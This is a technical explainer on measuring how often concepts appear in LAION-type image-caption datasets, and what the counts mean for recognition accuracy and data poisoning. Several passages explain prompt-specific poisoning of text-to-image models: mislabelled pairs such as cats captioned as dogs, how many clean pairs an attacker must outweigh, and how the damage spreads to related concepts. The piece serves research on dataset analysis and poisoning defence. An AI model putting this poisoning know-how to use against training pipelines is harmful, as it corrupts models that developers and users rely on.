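# How often concepts appear in web-scale image-caption datasets, and what follows for model quality and data poisoning

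## Image-caption datasets and what it means to count a concept

An image-caption dataset is a collection of pairs, each made up of a picture and a piece of text called a caption. Developers use these datasets to train recognition models, which match pictures to words, and text-to-image models, which draw a picture from a written prompt. Some older datasets relied on people to describe each photograph, which kept them small. MS-COCO, a well-known example, has about 330,000 pairs. The large datasets have hundreds of millions or billions of pairs because their makers collected pictures and text from the web automatically.

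The total number of image-caption pairs in a dataset is a poor guide to how often any one concept appears. Predicting how well a model will recognise an accordion, or how many poisoned accordion images would spoil a generator's pictures of accordions, requires the number of pairs that concern accordions. That number depends a good deal on how the pairs are counted.

### How a LAION-type dataset is made

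Most open research on this question uses datasets from LAION, a non-profit. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) traces its start to Christoph Schuhmann, a German high-school teacher, in 2021. *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) describes most fully how the datasets were built. The LAION team started from Common Crawl, a public archive that has copied web pages since 2008 and publishes a snapshot roughly every month. Recent snapshots contain around 3 billion pages each. From the archive's metadata, the team took every HTML image tag that had alt-text, the words a web author supplies in case the picture does not load. Screen readers also speak alt-text aloud and search engines use it to index pages, so authors who think about it write it for those uses. The team then sorted the texts by language, downloaded the pictures,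 and dropped any pair with fewer than 5 characters of text or less than 5 kilobytes of image.

The team then scored every remaining pair with CLIP, an image-text matching model from OpenAI, and discarded English pairs with a similarity below 0.28 and all others below 0.26. This removed about 90 percent of some 50 billion candidates, far more than the previous step, and left just under 6 billion. Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues (2021) had set the threshold at 0.3 for the earlier LAION-400M dataset after looking at examples.

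*Who's in and who's out?* (2024) calls the collection before CLIP scoring the "raw dataset" and what remains afterward the "filtered dataset". LAION released only filtered datasets, so a count on one of them covers only the pairs that an older CLIP model scored highly enough to keep. If that model represented a concept poorly, good pairs for the concept could have scored low and been removed, and nobody counting the released data could tell this apart from rarity on the web. Duplicates can instead inflate counts. The LAION-400M team identified duplicates by web address and alt-text, so the same photograph on two sites can count twice.

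LAION-5B is published as a table without pictures. Each row holds an identifier, the picture's web address, the caption, the height and width, the CLIP similarity, and two automatic scores, one for watermarks and one for sexually explicit or otherwise unsafe content. Anyone who wants the pictures has to fetch them from the original sites.

According to *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), OpenAI built CLIP's own training data by searching for pairs whose text matched one of roughly 500,000 queries and keeping at most 20,000 pairs per query, for about 400 million in all. The cap reduces how often the most common concepts appear, and LAION's procedure has no equivalent limit. OpenAI never released its dataset, so outside researchers count concepts in LAION's data instead.

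### Sizes, and what is available today

| Dataset | Pairs at release | Available now |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-400M | 413 million | Re-released as relaion400m |
| LAION-5B | 5.85 billion | Re-LAION-5B, 5.53 billion |
| LAION-2B-en (the English part of LAION-5B) | 2.32 billion | 2.16 billion, or 2.1 billion in the stricter version |
| LAION-Aesthetics, predicted score 5 or higher | 600 million | A much smaller aesthetic subset, relaion-art |

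LAION withdrew LAION-5B on 19 December 2023, after David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported 1,008 links in it to suspected child sexual abuse material. LAION (2024) announced a cleaned replacement, Re-LAION-5B, on 30 August 2024. It has a "research" version and a stricter "research-safe" version that also leaves out most sexually explicit material. LAION lists 2.16 billion English rows for the research version and 2.1 billion for the research-safe version. Both versions and LAION's re-release of LAION-400M are on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets and models, and users must accept conditions before downloading them. Hugging Face's notice *Access to this dataset has been disabled* now replaces at least one copy of the original data and directs users to the new version.

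Re-LAION-5B has about 320 million fewer pairs than the original, and the safety filter that LAION describes accounts for only about 65 million of them. For most concepts, a share of the pairs measured on the old release should carry over to the new one, but a raw count will not.

The name LAION-Aesthetics covers several subsets of very different sizes. Schuhmann (2022), in *LAION-Aesthetics*, describes a small model that predicts how people would rate a picture from 1 to 10, and a series of English subsets selected by minimum predicted score: 1.2 billion pairs at 4.5 or higher, 600 million at 5 or higher, and so on down to 625,000 at 6.5. An earlier series had subsets of 8 million and 120 million pairs. Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Nightshade*, counted concepts in a 600-million-pair version, while Taylor and colleagues audited the 1.2-billion-pair version. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues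 (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, report that 23.1 million mismatched pairs make up 14.34 percent of their copy, which implies a total of about 161 million and matches none of Schuhmann's subsets. At best, these counts can be compared as shares. The 600-million-pair subset is also hard to obtain now, since the aesthetic subset that LAION has re-released, relaion-art, has between 1 and 10 million rows.

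LAION-5B draws on web snapshots up to September 2022, and *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that a large portion of its images has since gone offline. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) treats this as an obstacle to reproducing any work on LAION data. Dead links don't affect counts of words in captions, because the captions are stored in the dataset's table. But a count of what the images show can include only those still online, and there is no reason to expect images of every concept to disappear at the same rate.

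These datasets represent the training data of the first Stable Diffusion very well, since Schuhmann reports that its developers used the 600-million subset. Developers have since become wary of disclosing their training data. Taylor and colleagues point to the 2024 model card for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, which mentions only "a wide variety of data", some of it synthetic. Captions have also changed. Oh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions*, describe machine-written captions as standard for text-to-image training, with a vision-language model writing a dense description of each picture to replace the alt-text. Their release covers about 490 million images, with captions that average roughly 164 to 189 words in the subsets they compared. Captions this long name many things that alt-text leaves out, so recaptioning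 the same pictures will yield much higher word counts. A count is therefore hard to interpret unless researchers state which captions it covers.

### How models learn from pairs

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) consists of two networks, one for pictures and one for text. Each turns its input into a vector, a list of numbers, and both kinds of vector share one space. Training compares every picture in a batch of picture-caption pairs with every caption in the batch. Similarity is measured by the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Both networks are then adjusted so that each picture scores higher with its own caption than with the others. The shared space allows CLIP to classify pictures without further training, as Vo (2026) explains in *From Pixels to Prompts*. A user writes one sentence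 for each candidate category, such as "A photo of a dog" and "A photo of a cat", and picks the category whose sentence vector is closest to the picture's. This is called zero-shot classification because the model has had no training examples made for the task. Schuhmann and colleagues report that CLIP raised the best zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, a test with 1,000 object categories, from 11.5 percent to 76.2 percent. The web pairs used in training may still have included thousands of dogs, so Udandarao and colleagues question whether "zero-shot" is a meaningful description.

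A text-to-image diffusion model learns to remove noise. The training procedure mixes a random amount of noise into a picture and gives the network the result, along with a vector encoding of the caption. The network predicts the noise, and the procedure adjusts the network to reduce its error. A caption that mentions a dog makes the noise in a dog picture easier to predict, so over many pairs the network comes to associate words with visual features. To produce a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at each step, with the user's prompt in place of the caption. By 2023, almost all leading models ran this process on compressed pictures, a method called latent diffusion, which Shan and colleagues credit with making training on very large datasets affordable. Training the first Stable Diffusion still took about 150,000 GPU hours, or 600,000 US dollars. Developers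 therefore often continue training an existing model on a smaller batch of new pairs, which is called update training here. They made Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1.5 and 2.1 this way.

In prompt-specific poisoning, an attacker adds bad image-caption pairs to the training data so that a model draws the wrong thing for one chosen concept. For example, the attacker might add pictures of cats with captions about dogs until the prompt "a dog running in snow" produces a cat. Shan and colleagues argue that the attacker has to outweigh only the clean pairs for that concept and closely related ones, however large the rest of the dataset is.

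### Concepts, counts and shares

A concept is anything a caption can name and an image can show, such as an object, a style, a person or an activity. To count concepts, researchers must start with a list of them. Udandarao and colleagues took 4,029 concepts from 27 test datasets, including activities such as brushing teeth. Shan and colleagues used the nouns among the 22,833 valid English words they found in the captions. The choice matters for rare concepts, because only the list from test datasets can include concepts that never appear in the captions.

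A concept's count is a number of pairs, and its share is that number divided by the total in the dataset. A share of 0.04 percent means 240,000 pairs in a dataset of 600 million and about 165,000 in LAION-400M. Shares do not add up to 100 percent because one caption can name several concepts or none on the list.

The figures below are invented, for a dataset of one million pairs.

| Concept | Caption names it | Share | Caption names it or something close in meaning | Image shows it |
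|---|---|---|---|---|
| woman | 30,000 | 3% | 75,000 | 160,000 |
| dog | 9,000 | 0.9% | 16,000 | 20,000 |
| beach | 6,000 | 0.6% | 15,000 | 11,000 |
| guitar | 600 | 0.06% | 1,500 | 1,400 |
| lighthouse | 250 | 0.025% | 900 | 300 |
| crane (the bird) | 200 | 0.02% | 450 | 90 |
| accordion | 60 | 0.006% | 400 | 80 |
| axolotl | 10 | 0.001% | 150 | 9 |
| hygrometer | 5 | 0.0005% | 300 | 40 |
| hurdy-gurdy | 2 | 0.0002% | 350 | 3 |

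Woman, dog and beach are the head of this distribution and account for nearly 98 percent of all namings. The other seven concepts form the long tail. There is no agreed line between head and tail, so a claim such as "most concepts are in the tail" needs a stated threshold. The choice of average also matters. The mean share in the table is 0.46 percent, about twenty times the median of 0.02 percent, because the three head concepts pull the mean up. Concept frequencies in real web datasets are similarly lopsided.

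### Named, meant and shown

The table has three counts for each concept because "how common is it?" can mean three things.

Word frequency, or how often captions name a concept, is the easiest count to get because it takes only a text search. Its weakness is that a word can have several senses. If 120 of the 200 "crane" captions concern building machinery, only 80 are about the bird. Taylor and colleagues had a similar problem when they searched the highest-scoring LAION-Aesthetics subset for terms describing groups of people. "White" or "whites" appeared in 9,617 captions, many of which presumably describe objects such as walls or dresses.

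Captions can also refer to a concept without using its name. When Schuhmann and colleagues searched LAION-5B with CLIP for a pink photo of Tokyo, the top result had the caption "pink, japan, aesthetic image". A word search for "Tokyo" would miss it. Semantic frequency is meant to recover such cases by adding the pairs for neighbouring concepts, so that "puppy" counts towards "dog". The nearer a neighbour has to be, the fewer pairs this adds. The 350 pairs for the hurdy-gurdy in the table are mostly of other folk instruments, and it is debatable whether they teach a model anything about hurdy-gurdies. Adding neighbours also doesn't remove construction machinery from the count for cranes, the birds.

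Captions are also an incomplete record of what the images show, because people leave out whatever seems obvious or irrelevant. A shop's alt-text describes the dress but not the woman wearing it. Similarly, Taylor and colleagues suggest that captions may seldom mention that someone is white because people treat whiteness as the default. Captions can also mention things that aren't in the image. A "beach towel" may be photographed against a plain background, with no beach in sight, and the pair can still easily pass the CLIP filter, which scores the caption as a whole. Finding out what the images show requires downloading them and running a recognition model on each one, and that model's mistakes will affect the results.

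The matched frequency of a concept is the number of pairs in which the caption names it and the image shows it. This can be well below both the caption count and the image count. Of the 200 captions with "crane" and the 90 pictures of the bird, perhaps 70 belong to the same pairs. Udandarao and colleagues use matched frequency to study model performance, a sensible choice because a pair teaches a model what a concept looks like only if it contains both the name and the thing. To study poisoning, Shan and colleagues count captions, including those that name related concepts, because unpoisoned pictures of puppies and wolves also help preserve what a model has learned about dogs.

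## Counting a concept's name in the captions

Counting how often a word appears in the captions takes only a text search. Most of the judgement is in choosing which concepts to search for and what counts as a match, and both choices can change the result a lot.

### From captions to counts

Udandarao and colleagues describe the procedure in the most detail. They start with their list of 4,029 concepts, which are class names and nouns that appear in at least five test examples.

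A part-of-speech tagger then picks out the common and proper nouns in the captions, and lemmatisation reduces each word to its dictionary form, so that "dogs" becomes "dog". Without lemmatisation, a search for "dog" would miss captions that only mention "dogs". But lemmatisation can also merge words that should stay separate. If it turns "glasses" into "glass", spectacles are counted as drinking glasses. Counting activities such as diving also requires keeping the verbs.

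Next they build an inverted index. The dataset's table lists the words for each pair, while an inverted index lists the pairs for each word. Suppose a dataset has these five (invented) captions:

1. Old street sign in Lisbon
2. Neon sign above a quiet street
3. Street signs, set of 4
4. Zodiac sign necklace
5. Dogs in the street

Part of the index would look like this:

| Word | Pairs |
|---|---|
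| sign | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| street | 1, 2, 3, 5 |
| dog | 5 |
| neon | 2 |

The word frequency of "sign" is the length of its list, which is 4. For a name of several words, Udandarao and colleagues look up each word separately and keep only the pairs that are on every word's list. "Street sign" therefore gets a count of 3, for pairs 1, 2 and 3. The correct count is 2, because the second caption is about a neon sign in a street, not a street sign.

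Searching for the exact phrase avoids this problem. Udandarao and colleagues did this for people's names with a suffix array, a sorted index for finding any string of characters in a text. They searched the captions of LAION-Aesthetics for 50,000 people listed in Wikidata, a public database, and found about 10,000 of them. Some of the other 40,000 may appear in captions that give only a surname or use a different spelling.

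An index of this kind counts image-caption pairs, so a caption that contains "dog" four times counts once. Samuel, Ben-Ari and colleagues (2023), in *Generating images of rare concepts using pre-trained diffusion models*, counted occurrences instead, which gives extra weight to captions that repeat a word. Their method is otherwise much simpler. They removed everything except letters and numbers from each caption, split it into single words and two-word phrases, and counted how often each occurred.

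The simpler method is also far faster. Samuel and colleagues needed about 4 hours on three 36-core servers, even though one of their two datasets was LAION-2B, which has over 2 billion captions. Udandarao and colleagues report 7,200 hours, or 300 days, to build the text index for LAION-400M on a single 48-core server. Tagging and lemmatisation probably account for most of the difference. Once the index exists, looking up a word takes about the same time however many captions there are. Udandarao and colleagues have also released their counts, so it's worth checking their list for a concept before building anything.

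### Choosing the list

Shan and colleagues took their nouns from the captions and used WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning, to discard invalid words. Not all of the 22,833 remaining words are nouns, so the number of concepts must be smaller. Although a list like this covers everyday vocabulary well, it contains only single words, so it includes "fantasy" and "art" but not "fantasy art", one of the concepts they later attack.

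Udandarao and colleagues used a list that reflects what researchers like to test, including many bird species and aircraft models. Some entries are labels that hardly anyone would write in a caption, such as "1993 Volvo 240 Sedan".

Samuel and colleagues counted every one- and two-word phrase, so they didn't need to choose a list beforehand. They then looked up the class names from three test datasets: ImageNet (objects and animals in general), CUB (birds) and iNaturalist (species of all kinds). They added the counts for each name's synonyms. The table shows how many classes fell into each range of occurrences in LAION-2B.

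| Test dataset | Classes | Over 1 million | 10,000 to 1 million | Under 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 235 | 509 | 256 |
| CUB | 200 | 0 | 22 | 178 |
| iNaturalist | 7,077 | 0 | 7 | 7,070 |

The captions and the counting method are the same in every row, yet the share of classes with under 10,000 occurrences rises from 26 percent to 89 percent to 99.9 percent. Whether most concepts are rare therefore depends at least as much on the list of concepts as on the dataset. *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?* (2024) reports that even within ImageNet, the classes that are rare in LAION-400M are mostly fine-grained biological names, such as "barn spider" and "gyromitra" (a fungus), while the frequent classes include "T-shirt", "mobile phone" and "goose".

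Limiting phrases to two words probably makes some birds look rarer in the captions than they are. A name like "western scrub jay" has three words, so a table of one- and two-word phrases has no entry for it.

Some researchers also set a minimum count, which excludes rare concepts from the analysis. In *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, Qu and Xie (2025) studied how often pairs of words appear together in LAION-400M captions. They removed common function words, lemmatised the rest, and kept only words with more than 10,000 occurrences, which left 21,718. This cutoff is reasonable for their purpose, because counts of word pairs get very noisy when the words themselves are rare. But the list is unsuitable for describing the tail, because it leaves out every word with a count below about 0.0024 percent of the dataset's 413 million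 pairs.

The table above shows that a minimum count of 10,000 in LAION-2B would eliminate a quarter of the ImageNet classes and nearly every species in iNaturalist. The same minimum would eliminate even more in LAION-400M, which is less than a fifth of the size. Qu and Xie also reduce ImageNet's longer class names to their last word, so "king charles spaniel" becomes "spaniel". A rare breed then gets the count of a much more common category.

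*Demystifying CLIP Data*, an attempt to reconstruct how OpenAI selected CLIP's training pairs, shows the same effect on a much longer list. It matched 500,000 entries against a pool of 1.6 billion pairs, and only about 16,000 entries, or 3.2 percent, had more than 20,000 matches.

The length of a word list is therefore not much help in judging it. Qu and Xie got 21,718 words by setting a minimum count, and Shan and colleagues got a similar number, 22,833, by checking words against a dictionary.

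### Word counts for LAION-Aesthetics

Shan and colleagues found that over 92 percent of the concepts they studied each appeared in less than 0.04 percent of the 600 million pairs in their version of LAION-Aesthetics, or fewer than 240,000 pairs.

They also give figures for ten concepts sampled from the words that people use most often in prompts for Midjourney, a commercial image generator. Multiplying a concept's share by 600 million gives its count, which is about 1.3 million pairs for "night" (0.0022 × 600 million) and about 52,000 for "alien" (0.000087 × 600 million).

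| Concept | Share of pairs whose caption names it | Number of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| night | 0.22% | 1,320,000 |
| portrait | 0.17% | 1,020,000 |
| face | 0.13% | 780,000 |
| dragon | 0.049% | 294,000 |
| fantasy | 0.040% | 240,000 |
| sculpture | 0.032% | 192,000 |
| anime | 0.027% | 162,000 |
| neon | 0.024% | 144,000 |
| palette | 0.018% | 108,000 |
| alien | 0.0087% | 52,200 |

The ten words have a mean share of 0.07 percent of the training captions and a median of 0.036 percent. Users type these words often, but six of the ten are at or below 0.04 percent, so popularity in prompts does not guarantee a large share of the captions.

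In the smaller copy of LAION-Aesthetics that Udandarao and colleagues used, the same share for "alien" would mean only about 14,000 pairs.

Shan and colleagues write in the paper's abstract that the number of training samples for a concept is generally "on the order of thousands", but all ten counts are well above that. Even "alien" has more than 50,000. A concept would have fewer than 10,000 pairs in this dataset only if its share were below about 0.0017 percent, a fifth of the share for "alien". Many nouns may well be that rare, but the 92 percent figure doesn't show whether they are, because it only puts those concepts below 240,000 pairs.

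The phrase does fit a much smaller dataset in the same paper. To test poisoning on a model trained from scratch, Shan and colleagues used 1 million pairs from Conceptual Captions, a cleaned collection of about 3.3 million web image-caption pairs. The 121 concepts they attacked had an average of 2,260 clean pairs each, including pairs for related concepts. For models that others had already trained on hundreds of millions of pairs, they give an average of 986,000. These averages are about 0.23 percent of 1 million pairs and 0.16 percent of 600 million, so the concepts are about equally sparse in both datasets, and nearly all of the difference comes from dataset size. Applying "thousands" to the larger models would underestimate the number of clean pairs for these concepts by a factor of more than 400.

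Shares also help in deciding whether a random sample of captions is enough. It is for common concepts, but rare ones need a full count. A concept's expected count in a sample is its share times the sample size, and the standard error is roughly the square root of that count. In 1 million captions, "night" should appear about 2,200 times, with a standard error of 47, or 2 percent. "Alien" should appear about 87 times, with a standard error of 11 percent. A concept with 1,000 pairs in the full dataset would be expected only once or twice and might not appear at all.

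### How word counts go wrong

A word with several meanings, like "crane", gets too high a count. Udandarao and colleagues found many such words among their most frequent concepts, including "watch", "bear", "fly", "park" and "face". "Face" is also in the table above, where its 780,000 captions presumably include some about clock faces and cliff faces. Part-of-speech tagging can separate "a bear" from "to bear" but not a river bank from a savings bank, and alt-text is often too fragmentary for a tagger to work well. The simplest check is to read a hundred randomly chosen captions that contain the word. If 40 of them are about something else, the count is too high by about two-thirds.

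Searching for a single name undercounts a concept that has several names or spellings. One of the concepts Shan and colleagues attack is "hair drier", and a search for exactly those words would miss every caption that says "hair dryer". Udandarao and colleagues list one aircraft as "707320", which won't match a caption that says "Boeing 707-320". The usual sign is an implausibly low count, or zero, for something familiar. Udandarao and colleagues leave concepts with a count of zero out of their main plots because their search can miss concepts that are there. Adding up the counts for synonyms, as Samuel and colleagues do, recovers some of the missing captions, but it also counts captions that use those synonyms in other senses.

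Names of several words can cause two kinds of false match. A search for captions that contain every word of a name also finds captions where the words appear separately, as with the neon sign in the street, and this is more likely in long captions. A search for a single word such as "dog" also counts captions that mention a hot dog. Comparing the every-word count with an exact-phrase count gives a good idea of how serious the first problem is, and if the two are close, either will do. To deal with the second problem, a researcher can subtract the captions in which the word is part of a known longer name.

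An English list also misses captions in other languages. Only about 40 percent of the pairs in LAION-5B are in its English part, so dividing an English word count by all 5.85 billion pairs makes every concept look rarer than it is. A sharp drop in a concept's share between the English part and the full dataset suggests that the list is missing captions in other languages. Foreign words can also add false matches, as when a count of "chat" includes French captions about cats. Translating the list only partly fixes the missed captions, because Chinese and Japanese don't put spaces between words, and a program that splits captions at spaces won't find the translated names. *Meta CLIP 2*, which extends name matching to 329 languages, uses special software to split text in such languages.

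Many captions are boilerplate that websites reuse across images. *Learning Audio-Video Modalities from Image Captions* (2022) notes that several images in Conceptual Captions have the same caption, such as "an image of digital art". In that study, each image was matched to up to 10 video clips, and about 400 of the 97,000 captions ended up with 50 or more clips, so each of those 400 belonged to at least five images. That is a small fraction, but Conceptual Captions is a cleaned dataset, and raw alt-text is likely to be worse. Boilerplate inflates the counts of words such as "image", "art" and "portrait", and removing duplicate images doesn't help when the images are all different. Counting the distinct captions that contain a word, as well as the image-caption pairs, reveals the problem. If a word appears in 10,000 pairs but only 50 distinct captions, its count mostly reflects a few websites'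 templates, whereas 9,000 distinct captions would probably be fine.

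## Counting what captions mean rather than the words they use

Searching captions for a concept's name counts captions that use the name for something else and misses captions that call the concept by another name. Some researchers try to correct these errors by grouping words with similar meanings. Others ask a language model for synonyms and then have a model check the captions. Those who study people or artists add up the counts for all the names each person goes by. The correction can be very large. In LAION-2B, one actor has 172 images under one spelling of her name and 12,177 under another.

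### Grouping words by distance

Shan and colleagues start with how often each noun appears in LAION-Aesthetics captions. They run each noun through CLIP's text encoder to get a vector, then measure the straight-line (L2) distance between every two vectors. Two concepts count as related if they are less than 4.8 apart, a threshold the researchers based on distances they measured between synonyms. A concept's semantic frequency combines its own image-caption pairs with those of all its related concepts.

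Write N for the number of pairs in the dataset, P(c) for the set of pairs whose caption names concept c, and f(c) for the concept's vector. The two frequencies are:

- word frequency: w(c) = |P(c)| / N
- semantic frequency: s(c) = |union of P(c′) over all c′ with ‖f(c) − f(c′)‖ < 4.8| / N

A concept is at distance 0 from itself, so the union always includes its own pairs and s(c) is never smaller than w(c). The gap between the two varies enormously across the ten concepts from Midjourney prompts.

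| Concept | Word frequency | Semantic frequency | Ratio | Rank by word | Rank by meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| night | 0.22% | 1.69% | 7.7 | 1 | 2 |
| portrait | 0.17% | 3.28% | 19 | 2 | 1 |
| face | 0.13% | 0.85% | 6.5 | 3 | 5 |
| dragon | 0.049% | 0.104% | 2.1 | 4 | 7 |
| fantasy | 0.040% | 0.047% | 1.2 | 5 | 8 |
| sculpture | 0.032% | 0.98% | 31 | 6 | 3 |
| anime | 0.027% | 0.036% | 1.3 | 7 | 9 |
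| neon | 0.024% | 0.93% | 39 | 8 | 4 |
| palette | 0.018% | 0.38% | 21 | 9 | 6 |
| alien | 0.0087% | 0.012% | 1.4 | 10 | 10 |

Counting by meaning instead of by word raises "sculpture" from 192,000 pairs to 5.9 million and "neon" from 144,000 to 5.6 million, while "fantasy" and "anime" hardly change. "Fantasy" has a higher word frequency than "neon", but "neon" has about 20 times the semantic frequency of "fantasy". Roughly 38 of every 39 pairs counted for "neon" have captions that don't contain the word. Whether a model learns anything about neon from those pairs depends on which words the encoder placed near "neon", so a semantic count should include a list of those words.

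The table also suggests that the method leaves out some related concepts. The semantic frequency of "fantasy" is 0.047 percent, lower than the word frequency of "dragon", so "dragon" can't be a neighbour of "fantasy". Shan and colleagues note that "a dragon" and "fantasy art" are far apart in the text encoder's space even though they are related in many contexts. Distance between text vectors is better at identifying words with similar meanings than words for things that tend to appear in the same pictures.

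Over 92 percent of concepts have a semantic frequency below 0.2 percent, or 1.2 million pairs, and the highest semantic frequency is 4.17 percent, about 25 million pairs. For word frequency, the cutoff for the same percentage of concepts was 0.04 percent, so including neighbours makes it five times higher. Popular prompt words are also unusually common by this measure, with six of the ten in the table above 0.2 percent.

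### What the distance threshold does to the count

A larger threshold can only add neighbours, so raising it can make a concept look more common. In another of Shan and colleagues' experiments, an average of 5 out of 2,000 concepts were within a distance of 3.0 from the poisoned one, 18 within 6.0 and 70 within 9.0. If the distances are comparable, a threshold of 4.8 would give between 5 and 18 neighbours. But they measured these distances in the text space of Stable Diffusion XL, which may have a different scale.

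The same experiment offers some independent support for a cutoff in this region. With 100 bad pairs aimed at one concept, the attack also succeeded on 69 percent of pictures for concepts between 3.0 and 6.0 away, but on only 22 percent between 6.0 and 9.0 and 5 percent beyond that. The model seems to treat nearby concepts as related, but the effect fades with distance. Semantic frequency counts a neighbour at 4.7 in full and one at 4.9 not at all, so it would be more realistic to give close neighbours more weight than distant ones.

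The number of neighbours also depends on the length of the concept list. A list five times as long, with a similar mix of words, would have about five times as many neighbours within the same distance. Most of the added words would be rare and add few captions each, but semantic counts made from different lists still aren't strictly comparable.

A more basic mistake is to apply the 4.8 threshold to scaled vectors. Software that uses CLIP usually scales its vectors to length 1, and two vectors of length 1 can never be more than 2 apart, so every concept would be a neighbour of every other and all of them would get the same count. The threshold must therefore refer to vectors before scaling.

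Even with the right vectors, one threshold may not suit both common and rare concepts. Levi and Gilboa (2024), in *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP*, studied unscaled CLIP vectors for the captions and images of MS-COCO and found that frequent themes lie closer to the average vector than rare ones. They attribute this to training batches often containing several pictures of a common thing. The caption of one dog picture also fits the next dog picture, but training treats that pairing as wrong, and vectors near the average reduce the penalty. If single words follow this pattern, common words would be closer to one another, so a fixed distance would tend to give them more neighbours than rare words. Levi and Gilboa worked with whole captions, and the ten concepts above are too few to show whether single words do the same. Measuring synonym distances separately for common and rare words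 would be sensible before settling on one threshold.

A second problem is that the encoder learned rare words from few captions, so their vectors are probably less reliable. The method is therefore likely to be weakest for the concepts whose counts matter most. Words with several senses are also a problem, because each word gets only one vector. If the vector for "crane" is closer to building machinery than to birds, the method will add captions about forklifts to the count for the bird.

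Captions can be double-counted in two ways. The first is by adding the counts for related words. If 9,000 captions name "dog", 4,000 name "puppy" and 1,000 name both, the counts add up to 13,000 but cover only 12,000 pairs, which is why the formula above uses a union. Shan and colleagues write only that they combine the samples, which could mean a sum or a union. The second way is built into the method, because a caption about a puppy counts towards "puppy", "dog" and every other neighbour of "puppy". With 5 to 18 neighbours per concept, each mention counts 6 to 19 times across the list. Semantic counts for different concepts therefore can't be added up, and near-synonyms will all look common because they share the same captions.

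For these reasons, semantic frequency is a poor estimate of how many captions are about sculptures. It is better suited to estimating how much training data affects what a model has learned about a concept, including data about related concepts. Poisoning depends on this quantity, and Shan and colleagues found that semantic frequency tracks the success of their attacks better than word frequency does. Calculating it also takes little compute, because the encoder processes only the list of concepts, not the captions.

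### Asking a language model for synonyms and checking the captions

Parashar, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *The Neglected Tails in Vision-Language Models*, wanted the number of captions that refer to a particular thing, such as one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They worked in three steps:

1. Ask ChatGPT for common ways of referring to the concept.
2. Search the captions for the concept's name and all the synonyms.
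3. For each caption found, ask another language model, Llama 2, whether the concept in the caption refers to a given definition, and discard the caption if the answer is no.

Their example is "tiger", defined as *Panthera tigris*, a large, striped Asian cat. The table compares the procedure with a word search and with grouping by distance on five captions. The first, second and fifth captions are invented, and the last column assumes that "lion" is a neighbour of "tiger".

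| Caption | Word search | Synonyms, unchecked | Synonyms, checked | Grouped with "lion" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengal tiger in long grass | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Panthera tigris, Ranthambore | no | yes | yes | no |
| tiger shark swimming in water | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Tiger Woods, a famous golf player | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Lion cubs at play | no | no | no | yes |
| Count | 3 | 4 | 2 | 4 |

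Only the checked count is right. The word search is off by only one because its one missed caption offsets one of its two false matches. Adding synonyms without checking the matches finds the missed caption but still counts the shark and the golfer. Grouping counts them too, along with the lions.

Searching only for a concept's official name can miss most of the relevant captions. Parashar and colleagues found that "ATM" is ten times as frequent in LAION as "cash machine", the name ImageNet uses. They also found that using the more frequent name in prompts improves recognition. But when language models suggest synonyms, the names are sometimes too broad. ChatGPT listed "big cat" as a synonym for tiger, which Parashar and colleagues worried could be confused with another ImageNet class, "tabby cat". They therefore used a CLIP-type text encoder to drop any synonym closer to another class than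 to its own.

This safeguard covers only confusion with other classes on the list. The supplement to *The Neglected Tails in Vision-Language Models* gives "avro rj85" as the most frequent synonym for the BAE 146-200 aircraft. The Avro RJ85 is a later version of that aircraft, which may be close enough for a count of four-engined regional jets but not for a count of the 146-200. Broad synonyms distort counts the most because they tend to be the most frequent. It is worth printing the count for each synonym separately and reading some captions for any that contributes more than the concept's own name.

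The definition matters as much as the synonyms. "Samoyed" can mean a breed of dog or a member of a people in northwestern Siberia, and Parashar and colleagues took their definitions from a source that lists both. To choose between such definitions, they collected 32 image-caption pairs for each concept and tried definitions until precision, the percentage of captions kept by Llama 2 that were correct, exceeded 85 percent.

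The check is useful, but 32 pairs are very few. If 28 of the 32 were correct (87.5 percent), the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 72 to 95 percent. Choosing the definition that does best on those same 32 pairs also makes the result look somewhat better than it is. A second set of pairs, used only after the definition is fixed, would give a fairer figure.

Precision also doesn't measure how many relevant captions the procedure missed. Recall does, because it is the share of all relevant captions that the method finds, but calculating it would require labels for what every caption means, and LAION has no such labels. Parashar and colleagues acknowledge that they can't accurately evaluate the precision or the recall of their counts. Reading a sample of the captions that the language model rejected would show roughly how many it rejected wrongly, but it wouldn't reveal captions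 that use a name nobody searched for.

The method works best for concepts with clear boundaries. The supplement describes a dataset of textures in which "dotted" includes "polka dotted", and people use "smeared" and "stained" interchangeably. No filter can divide captions between classes that overlap like this. The supplement also reports that the search found at most one image each for two satellite-image classes, "annual crop" and "herbaceous vegetation", even with synonyms. Captions about fields and meadows are surely common, so these near-zero counts apply to satellite pictures with unusual labels and shouldn't be read as counts of the plants.

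#### Cost, and a cheaper way to check

The search is fast. Parashar and colleagues needed 5 hours to find 400 million captions in LAION-2B for the 1,000 ImageNet classes. For LAION-400M, they downloaded about 60 gigabytes of text instead of 10 terabytes of images. Asking ChatGPT for synonyms cost about 10 US cents per 1,000 concepts. Checking the captions takes much longer because each pair of caption and concept needs a separate question. At 100 answers per second, 400 million questions would take 46 days. Models have become cheaper and better since Llama 2, but they would still have to answer the same number of questions.

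As with a hand check of a word count, it is enough to check a random sample of the matching captions and multiply the search count by the share that are relevant. With 1,000 captions per concept, the standard error on that share is at most 1.6 percentage points. For 1,000 concepts this takes a million questions, or under 3 hours at the same speed. If a concept has fewer than 1,000 matches, all of them can be checked.

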